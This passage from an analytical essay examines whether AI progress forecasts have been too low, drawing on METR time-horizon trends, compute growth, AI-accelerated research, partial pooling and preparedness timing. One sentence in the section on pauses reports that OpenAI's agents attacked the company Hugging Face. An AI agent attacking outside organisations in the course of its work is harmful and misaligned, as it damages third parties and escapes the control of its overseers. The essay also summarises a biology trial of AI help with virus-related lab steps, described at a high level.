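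Lifland is the clearest example of a forecaster involved in both kinds of error. He underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021, and four years later he helped write a scenario that proved too fast, although his personal median was much later. Machine-learning experts underestimated progress on language benchmarks in 2022 and overestimated how much AI would help programmers in METR's 2025 trial. The two groups of experts were probably different people, and they were answering different kinds of questions. Raising the 2025 predictions to correct for the 2022 error would have made them worse.

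## Will the conditions behind the underestimates last?

Raising a forecast to correct for a past error makes sense only if the cause of that error persists and forecasters haven't already accounted for it. For example, computing power could keep growing fast for years without causing another underestimate, because forecasts that extend the recent trend already include that growth.

In November 2026, METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth per year. Suppose one forecaster assumes that this rate will continue for another year, and another assumes a doubling every seven months, as the expert panel's forecast implied in the spring. The last two columns of the table show the actual growth divided by each forecast, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

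| Actual doubling time | Growth in a year | Compared with the 3.6-month forecast | Compared with the seven-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 28 times | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The first forecaster's predictions will be too low only if growth speeds up again, and far too high if it returns to its old rate. The second forecaster's predictions will be too low even if growth continues at its current rate.

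### Do forecasters extend trends now?

Some respondents to the 2025 survey ignored the existing trend on Cybench and remarked only that the test was hard. Many forecasters have since stopped ignoring such trends, but the expert panel's spring forecast suggests that some still do. The panel's doubling time of seven months was longer than all three estimates that METR had published in January with its Time Horizon 1.1 tests: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

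A forecaster who extends the trend also has to choose where it starts, and depending on that choice, those figures imply growth of about 3.6, 6.9 or 17 times over a year. Starting from 2019 averages out more noise, while a forecaster who starts from 2024 would notice a change of pace sooner but has data on only a handful of AI systems. METR's November rate works out to a doubling about every 110 days, so a forecast based on the fastest January trend may be too high for 2026, although METR changed its tasks in between.

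Cotra's January 2026 forecast did extend the trend, yet within two months she thought it was much too low. Either the pace had changed, or it only seemed to have changed because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a very wide interval.

A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, suggests that progress sped up once and has been steady since. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

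By Naam's rule of thumb, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, close to METR's latest figure. So the two measures roughly agree, as one would expect since both rely on well-specified tests. Forecasts that kept extending the slower pre-2024 trend would have been too low ever since, and forecasts that extend the current trend will be accurate until the pace changes again.

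### Computing power and money

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost at most about $180 million. Few forecasters would guess that low now, so a slowdown in spending or chip supply would tend to make their forecasts too high.

Epoch AI expects one part of that supply to grow more slowly. The news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as much work by AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Their peak calculating speed was only 2.6 times as high. Much of the difference came from the switch from Nvidia's H200 chip to the newer GB300, which could do eight times as much of this work. The next switch should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times.

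These figures measure the capacity to run AI systems, not the computing power used to train new ones. They are also theoretical, and in a test with one model the newer chip ran at about half the predicted speed. But running capacity matters more for progress than it used to, because AI agents now do part of the research.

Growth in spending on those agents has to slow, perhaps within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. At that rate, it would reach about $780,000 a day after another year. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than list prices, but growth that fast would still be unsustainable.

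Another argument for a slowdown concerns *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth partly to a rapid expansion of this training, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a large share of computing budgets. If it uses 1% of a company's budget, the company can do ten times as much by spending only 9% more in total. If it uses half the budget, doing ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total spending. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, when much of the predicted period had passed.

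The effect of slower chip growth depends on how closely AI progress follows growth in computing power. If computing power grew half as fast and progress depended on nothing else, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the horizon would grow about threefold a year rather than tenfold. If instead half of progress came from better methods that needed no extra computing power, the doubling time would be 4.8 months and the horizon would grow nearly sixfold a year. The real effect would probably fall between the two, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

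METR, the best-informed outside group, found no evidence at Anthropic that computing power, data or algorithms would hold back progress over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, as thezvi notes. Electricity supply and chip production take years to expand, so a 12-month outlook has little bearing on forecasts for 2030.

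### Training methods that arrive unannounced

Reasoning models caused some of the largest underestimates because extending the existing trend would not have predicted them. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on its models' *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts unfamiliar text well. The data cover only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between the two therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning.

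A forecaster who looked only at pretraining in 2023 would have expected very little progress. Pretraining looks different today, since perplexity improved a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again in OpenAI's next internal model. If both stages of training now improve together, progress could be faster than the trend since 2024 implies. However, Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph comes from how the company measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

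A forecaster can't extrapolate from a method that doesn't exist yet, but can allow for the chance that one will appear. The big misses of 2021 to 2025 occurred around the time of two advances. If such advances arrive about twice in five years, the chance of at least one in the next year is roughly a third. That is a stronger reason to extend the upper end of a forecast than to raise its middle, because the trend since 2024 already includes the gain from reasoning models. A forecaster who extends that trend is implicitly assuming that something will replace reasoning models when their gains run out.

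Forecasters can also expect too much from a new method. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt thought there were good arguments that a huge expansion of reinforcement learning would make progress very fast, perhaps bringing METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by that August. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was about two hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without a very large jump.

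### AI that speeds up AI research

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and the evidence suggests that algorithms are still improving quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, though cheaper chips and competition probably explain some of the decline. AI systems now help find algorithmic improvements too. If they help more each year, the pace of improvement could keep rising, and forecasts that extend the current pace would again be too low.

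The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The 1.9 also depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less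 than its rivals do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which can't continue once it has caught up.

Part of the speed-up may also be a return to normal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions METR's warning that progress in its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow.

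The shape of the change is as uncertain as its size. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the same scores with a one-time jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump raises the level once, while a steeper line adds more every month, so the choice of fit matters more for longer-range forecasts. METR's line rises about 29 points a year. If the earlier pace was about 15 points, the alternative line rises about 25. After a year, METR's line would have risen four points more, which by Naam's rule means a time horizon about 1.7 times as long.

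METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute caused the current speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with other factors more important in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Both could be right, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing training compute any faster. The disagreement matters for forecasts because a speed-up that companies have bought will fade when budgets stop growing so fast, but one that comes from better AI could lead to further speed-ups.

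According to OpenAI's records, AI is doing more of the company's research work, but people still choose what to work on. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The mix of tasks probably changed as researchers learned what to delegate, so the rise may overstate or understate the improvement. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas.

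METR found a similar weakness in judgment when it tested models on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing research directions needs the same kind of judgment, human researchers will limit how far AI can speed up progress. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), warned for a similar reason that the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in agents' output.

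The speed-up nevertheless surprised people who follow AI very closely, including METR's own team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. This is good evidence that forecasters can still miss a change of pace. But they already know about this one, so their next forecasts will be too low for the same reason only if research speeds up by more than they now expect.

### Tests that run out

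Forecasters used to assume that difficult tests would stay difficult for years. AI scores on many of those tests are now close to the maximum, which leaves little room for underestimates. The bias could still return on new tests, where forecasters have no trend to extend and must rely mostly on how hard the questions look. The panel made roughly this kind of error on LiveCodeBench Pro.

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks in its test suite limit how long a horizon it can measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January suite had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant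 model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The measured trend depends on the tasks used. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because of the new tasks. A forecaster whose prediction was too low on that measure in January may have failed to anticipate the change in tasks as much as the change in AI.

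Even so, the growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

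The estimated growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. They would have finished those tasks faster than average, making the tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be even shorter than estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The horizon is still not a good measure of ordinary work, where Naam found that AI systems manage only far shorter tasks. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks that a computer can check, so the methods that helped AI systems reach top benchmark scores early help less where success is hard to define. Forecasts of benchmark scores may therefore remain too low, while forecasts for work that is harder to check may be about right or too high.

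### Pauses and conditional forecasts

Most of the past errors come from years when companies rarely chose to slow down, but in 2026 some did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That month Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

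The pauses have probably had little effect so far. If all progress stopped for two weeks, METR's horizon would be about 9% shorter than otherwise, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any single measurement. By November OpenAI had reported on GPT-6.2 and another internal model, and Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

Shelving a release can still affect forecasts, because many questions resolve only on public models. METR, for example, adds a model's time horizon to its tracker only once the model is public. If companies keep their best systems private, a forecast of the highest published horizon could be too high even while AI improves as fast as expected. Similarly, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no change of pace, and that the case for a faster pace depends largely on its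 unreleased models.

A forecast of what AI companies could achieve also differs from a forecast of what will happen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". Until then its documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some members had assumed they did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody holds progress back. She also sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce the chance to 20%. Her overall forecast should be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. If she decides she has been underestimating technical progress and raises the 50% to 60% and the 20% to 25%, her overall forecast rises to about 50%. Benchmark surprises are not direct evidence of how likely governments or companies are to slow down, so they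 give her no direct reason to change the 30%. But she may want to raise it, since faster progress and more incidents would make a pause more likely, and that would offset part of her correction.

The two kinds of forecast also need separate scoring. If a serious slowdown happens and no automated coder arrives by 2028, her 41% forecast will score slightly better than a 50% one would have. Her 50% forecast assumed no slowdown, so the outcome can't show that it was too high. Someone who counted it as an overestimate would correct future forecasts of technical progress in the wrong direction.

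### What to look for in 2027

Some observations over the next year would suggest that a cause of past underestimates had ended:

| Cause | Evidence that it had ended |
|---|---|
| Forecasters ignore trends | The expert panel's median forecasts imply growth close to the rates METR and Epoch AI have recently measured |
| Computing power grows fast | Total chip capacity grows much less than in the year to mid-2026, and companies cut their spending plans |
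| New training methods arrive unannounced | New models stay near the existing trend for a full year, although companies increase training |
| AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models, returns to about 15 points a year |
| Hard tests run out early | First-year scores on new benchmarks fall below the median forecast about as often as above it |

A slowdown will be hard to detect quickly. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon rose from 3.6 months to seven, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months instead of 3.2. In January, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half its estimate to more than twice it, so one new model could not show whether growth had slowed. After a year, the horizons implied by the two rates would differ by a factor of three, and results from several models would probably show which rate was right.

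A pause would make the evidence harder to interpret. If scores level off while companies are holding back, the technical causes may be as strong as ever, and progress could resume at full speed afterwards. Internal measures, especially scores per unit of computing power used, would help to distinguish a deliberate pause from a technical slowdown. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders may therefore have to judge the next change of pace without most of the best evidence.

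## Should every AI forecast be raised by the same amount?

A cause of past errors may still affect some kinds of forecast but not others. More training on tasks that a computer can check will raise scores on coding tests, but it may do little for a robot that washes dishes. A forecaster who has decided to correct for past errors could raise all her AI forecasts by the same proportion, correct each kind separately, or use a compromise that statisticians call *partial pooling*.

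On average, the seven quantities in the 2025 survey grew about 1.2 times as much as the median respondent expected. Multiplying all seven expected gains by that factor would have improved three forecasts (OSWorld, Cybench and revenue) and worsened the other four, even though the factor came from those same results.

### Errors by type of question

| Type of question | Main evidence | Direction of the errors |
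|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Six groups of forecasters since 2019 | Mostly too low, though some recent errors ran the other way |
| Revenue | Forecasts for the same few companies in 2025 | Too low |
| Adoption and usefulness | METR's trial with programmers, predictions by company leaders | Mostly too high |
| Physical tasks | Robotics milestones from a 2016 survey, one laboratory trial | Too high |
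| Public opinion | One poll question, public interest in the *AI 2027* scenario | Too high |

Only benchmark scores have enough results to support a separate correction, and many of those results share a cause. The survey respondents, Cotra and *AI 2027* all forecast too little revenue, but their forecasts covered largely the same companies in the same year, so they amount to about one result. Other financial forecasts aren't necessarily too low, since *AI 2027* expected OpenAI's valuation to rise faster than it did.

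The record on public opinion is just as limited. The 2025 survey puts the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem at 0.625%, but that figure depends on which months are averaged. Planned Obsolescence gives 1% for December 2025 alone, which would make the forecast of 2% twice the outcome instead of about three times.

The 2025 survey did not ask how many people or firms would use AI. Epoch AI thinks the survey's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a new edition of the survey, which asks about benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI tools and public opinion. Most of the areas with few results so far will therefore gain one or two when the year ends.

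Forecasts about physical tasks will take longer to check. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 thought that within ten years machines could automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. That forecast comes due in 2030 or 2031, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* questions what automating 47% of that time would mean, so it may be impossible to score even then.

### Partial pooling

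A forecaster who corrects each field separately will sometimes base a large correction on one lucky or unlucky result. If she uses one correction everywhere, she ignores real differences between fields. Partial pooling gives each field a mixture of its own average error and the overall average, and the mixture depends on how much data the field has:

field's correction = *w* × field's average error + (1 − *w*) × overall average error

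*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

This is the same shrinkage formula, with *n* and σ as before, but it pulls each correction towards the overall average instead of towards zero. The new quantity, τ, is the standard deviation of the fields' true biases around the overall average.

Suppose a forecaster's ten forecasts about coding tests were too low by 12 points on average (an average error of +12), and their errors were independent. Her only resolved forecast about laboratory work was 20 points too high (an error of −20). Individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, and she thinks the bias in each field typically differs from the overall average by about 10 points.

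1. The weight on the coding record is 100 / (100 + 225/10), or 0.82. The weight on the laboratory record is 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31.
2. The overall average gives more weight to the field with the more reliable record. She divides each field's average by τ² + σ²/*n*, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the same weights. This gives +3.2 points.
3. The coding correction is 0.82 × 12 + 0.18 × 3.2, or about +10 points.
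4. The laboratory correction is 0.31 × (−20) + 0.69 × 3.2, or about −4 points.

A single correction based on all eleven errors would have raised her forecasts in both fields by 9 points, even though her only laboratory result suggests lowering the laboratory forecasts. Correcting each field using only its own errors would have lowered her laboratory forecasts by 20 points because of one result.

The answer for the thin field depends heavily on τ:

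| How much fields differ (τ) | Correction for coding tests | Correction for laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +9.1 | +9.1 |
| 5 points | +9.6 | +4.2 |
| 10 points | +10.4 | −3.9 |
| 20 points | +11.3 | −13.1 |
| No limit | +12.0 | −20.0 |

The coding correction hardly changes with τ, but the laboratory correction changes sign. A forecaster with results from eight or ten fields could estimate τ from how far the fields' averages scatter. With only two fields, forecasters have to guess τ, and two sensible people could choose values that give laboratory corrections of opposite sign. Collecting more results would settle this faster than debating τ. If four more laboratory questions left the average error at −20, the correction with a τ of 10 would move from about −4 to −15.

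The method also covers fields with no resolved questions, such as household robots. The correction for such a field is the overall average, +3.2 points in this example, but its standard deviation is about 14 points because nobody knows how the new field differs from the others. The forecaster should therefore change the central estimate only slightly and widen the range.

To pool forecast errors for revenue and test scores, a forecaster would first have to express them in a common unit, such as actual growth divided by expected growth.

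### Biology: one test and one laboratory

In biology, forecasters made two large errors in opposite directions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on biosecurity and biology along with top generalist forecasters. They asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. Most respondents expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* that models from three companies now beat human experts on the test in the experts' own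 specialities.

Like the olympiad question, this one could resolve early only if the experts had underestimated AI. The study covered thirteen AI capabilities. By the time the institute published, one had arrived and a second probably had. The experts may prove right about the rest, or may have expected them too early. Still, selection alone doesn't easily explain an error of more than five years on a test that AI passed within months of the survey.

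The second error concerns whether AI helps people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without.

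The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the medians. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Source | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
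|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Suppose someone had concluded from the virology test that forecasters underestimate AI in biology. If they had multiplied the odds in the 27% forecast by 1.8, as in the earlier example, they would have raised it to 40%, nearly eight times the real rate. The respondents probably answered after the institute published the o3 result, so some of them may already have made a similar adjustment.

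Respondents also overestimated how well people would do without AI, so part of the forecast error had nothing to do with AI. Expectations about the laboratory work were wrong in both directions. Hong and colleagues found that assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder for novices than they had expected, while growing human cells was much easier.

The trial was too small to show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

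Hong and colleagues also used partial pooling to combine evidence across the five tasks and allow for differences between participants. On its own, the core sequence gave a success ratio of 0.79, which would mean that AI made people slightly worse. The pooled estimate for the same sequence was 1.32, and for a typical task of this kind it was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. As in the invented example, including results with more data reversed the direction of a result with little. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it changes the ranking of the forecasters. Superforecasters came closest to the success rates, while the virologists' ratio of 1.3 was closest to the pooled estimate of how much AI helps.

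Hong and colleagues suggest why a model can score higher than virologists on a test but give a beginner little help. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, released after the trial, gives people with basic training meaningful help with such weapons. That doesn't contradict the trial's result, which concerns earlier models.

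After they saw the results, the respondents lowered their forecasts. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, although four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 13%. By moving from 27% almost all the way to the trial's result of about 5%, the respondents gave a single small trial nearly full weight, and their new forecasts could easily prove too low on the next trial.

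### Near and distant forecasts

Metaculus forecasts were no less accurate at two years than at one, but almost nobody has scored AI forecasts over ten years or more. If a forecaster applies a lesson from short questions to long ones, the size of her correction grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose she concludes, from questions that resolved within a year or two, that progress runs 1.5 times as fast as forecasters expect. She would then expect an event forecast for two years away to happen eight months sooner. She would also move the expert panel's median for AGI, which was 24 years away when the experts gave it, from 2050 to 2042.

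Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose distant forecasts to trust, either. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. A cautious forecaster using partial pooling would therefore treat distant forecasts as a field with no results of its own, and give them a small correction and a wide range.

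Sarma and colleagues raise a different worry, that researchers' moves to earlier dates could reflect either real learning or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2024 survey's date was 18 years ahead, which fits either explanation.

### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters forecast lower numbers than experts for the laboratory trial, as they had in 2022 for AI benchmarks and carbon capture. Their lower forecasts were more accurate for the trial and carbon capture but not for the benchmarks, so raising all their forecasts further because of the benchmark results would have made the other two less accurate.

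The gap between superforecasters and experts on AI has also narrowed and, on some questions, reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between the two groups, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster's date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was two years earlier than the median expert's, and the median superforecaster's date for AGI was three years earlier. Superforecasters' ratings of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as experts' over nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The 2022 results therefore no longer justify raising superforecasters' forecasts more than experts'.

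The public's median date for the eight-hour horizon was 2037, nine years after the superforecasters' date, so no single correction could suit both groups. Separate corrections for experts in different professions seem less useful, since the institute found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

### Scores and dates

An error of a few points in a test score can shift a forecast date by months or years, depending on how fast the forecaster expects scores to rise. Suppose her estimate of a score is 6 points too low. If she expects scores to rise by 20 points a year, her date for reaching a given level will be about four months too late. If she expects 3 points a year, it will be two years too late. Average errors in dates are therefore largest for forecasters who expect slow progress, and they don't carry over to someone who expects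 fast progress. Correcting the growth rate, as with solar power, avoids this problem.

Date questions also have the selection problem described earlier, so a forecaster with both date and score questions should estimate her correction mainly from the score questions.

### One correction or several?

People who favour a single correction can point to the common factor behind benchmark scores. If better models drive progress in every field, and forecasters underestimate how fast models improve, then all their AI forecasts should be too low, even if some effects arrive late. They can also argue that most fields have too few results to support separate corrections, and that a forecaster who chooses her categories after seeing the errors can always find one that exempts the forecast she doesn't want to change. She should therefore choose the categories before she looks at the errors.

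The common factor, however, comes from comparing tests with other tests, so it doesn't measure how closely tests track laboratory work, programmers' speed or opinion polls. Forecasters have mostly expected too much in those three areas.

Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI's test results and overestimate its real use. Cotra called her 2025 errors "the reverse of the conventional wisdom", since her forecasts were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI cites a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI gets more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI notes revenue as a possible exception, because it grew faster than either group expected. Customers may be paying for tools whose benefits they haven't measured and may misjudge, as the programmers in METR's trial did.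 Or the tools may be more useful than the trials of early and mid-2025 could show.

Forecasts of what models can do are linked to forecasts of the effects, but correcting one doesn't mean correcting the other by as much. Respondents in the laboratory survey were asked to suppose that a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold benefit in the laboratory would only roughly double their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large disease outbreak caused by people, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

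## Is raising a forecast the same as preparing for early arrival?

A biosecurity expert who puts the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7% may want heavy spending on defences without thinking her estimate is too low, because an outbreak would cost far more than the defences. Similarly, a government might act as though advanced AI will arrive sooner than its advisers forecast, either because it thinks their forecast is biased or because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Past errors are evidence about bias but not about these harms, which would matter just as much if every past forecast had been perfect.

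### The best date to be ready

Suppose an agency must choose when to have defences ready against a new AI capability. If the capability arrives first, the agency loses *L* for each year it goes unprotected. If the defences are ready first, it pays *E* for each year they stand idle.

Consider whether to put the date off by one more month. If the capability has already arrived by then, the delay costs another month of *L*. If it hasn't, the delay saves a month of *E*. Delay is worthwhile until the two balance:

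P(arrival before the date) × *L* = P(arrival after the date) × *E*

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the best date is the one where

P(arrival before the date) = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If a year of being unready costs an agency as much as a year of being ready early, the agency should be ready by its median forecast date for AI's arrival. If a year unready costs nine times as much, it should be ready early enough that it sees only a 10% chance of AI arriving first.

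*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces this result back at least to a 1961 work by Raiffa and Schlaifer. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes its use in electricity grids, where operators have to decide how much reserve power to hold when renewable output is uncertain.

Here is an invented forecast, made in January 2027. The capability can't arrive in the first year. The chance that it has arrived is 10% after three years, 20% after four, 30% after five, 40% after seven, 50% after nine, 60% after 11, 70% after 15, 80% after 19, 90% after 25 and 100% after 35. The chance rises steadily between these points. Let *E* be $1 million and *L* be $9 million. The table gives average costs in millions of dollars.

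| Defences ready | Chance of being too late | Cost of being late | Cost of being early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0% | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| January 2030 | 10% | 0.9 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| January 2032 | 30% | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| January 2036 | 50% | 18.9 | 4.7 | 23.6 |

Aiming for the median costs about two and a half times as much as being ready in 2030, although the forecast has no bias at all. (These are dates for finishing. If the defences take two years to build, the agency has to start in January 2028.)

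### Adding a bias correction

Now suppose the forecaster's record convinces her, after any shrinkage, that progress runs 1.5 times as fast as she tends to expect. She divides every waiting time by 1.5, and users apply the same rule to the new dates. Different users have different costs:

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Best percentile | Date from the original forecast | Date after the correction |
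|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as much | 90th | January 2052 | September 2043 |
| The same | 50th | January 2036 | January 2033 |
| Four times as much | 20th | January 2031 | September 2029 |
| Nine times as much | 10th | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The correction moves the median by three years but the agency's date by only one. The agency had already set that date six years ahead of the median because preparing too late would be worse for it than preparing too early. The argument over bias therefore matters less to an agency like this than to someone who plans around the median.

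Preparing for early arrival depends more on the early end of a forecaster's range than on her median. If events arrive before her 10th-percentile dates 20% of the time, she should widen her range, even if her medians are fine. This is hard to check. Over ten independent forecasts, a calibrated forecaster has a 35% chance of seeing no event arrive that early, while a forecaster whose true rate is 20% has a 38% chance of seeing one or none.

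### Counting caution twice

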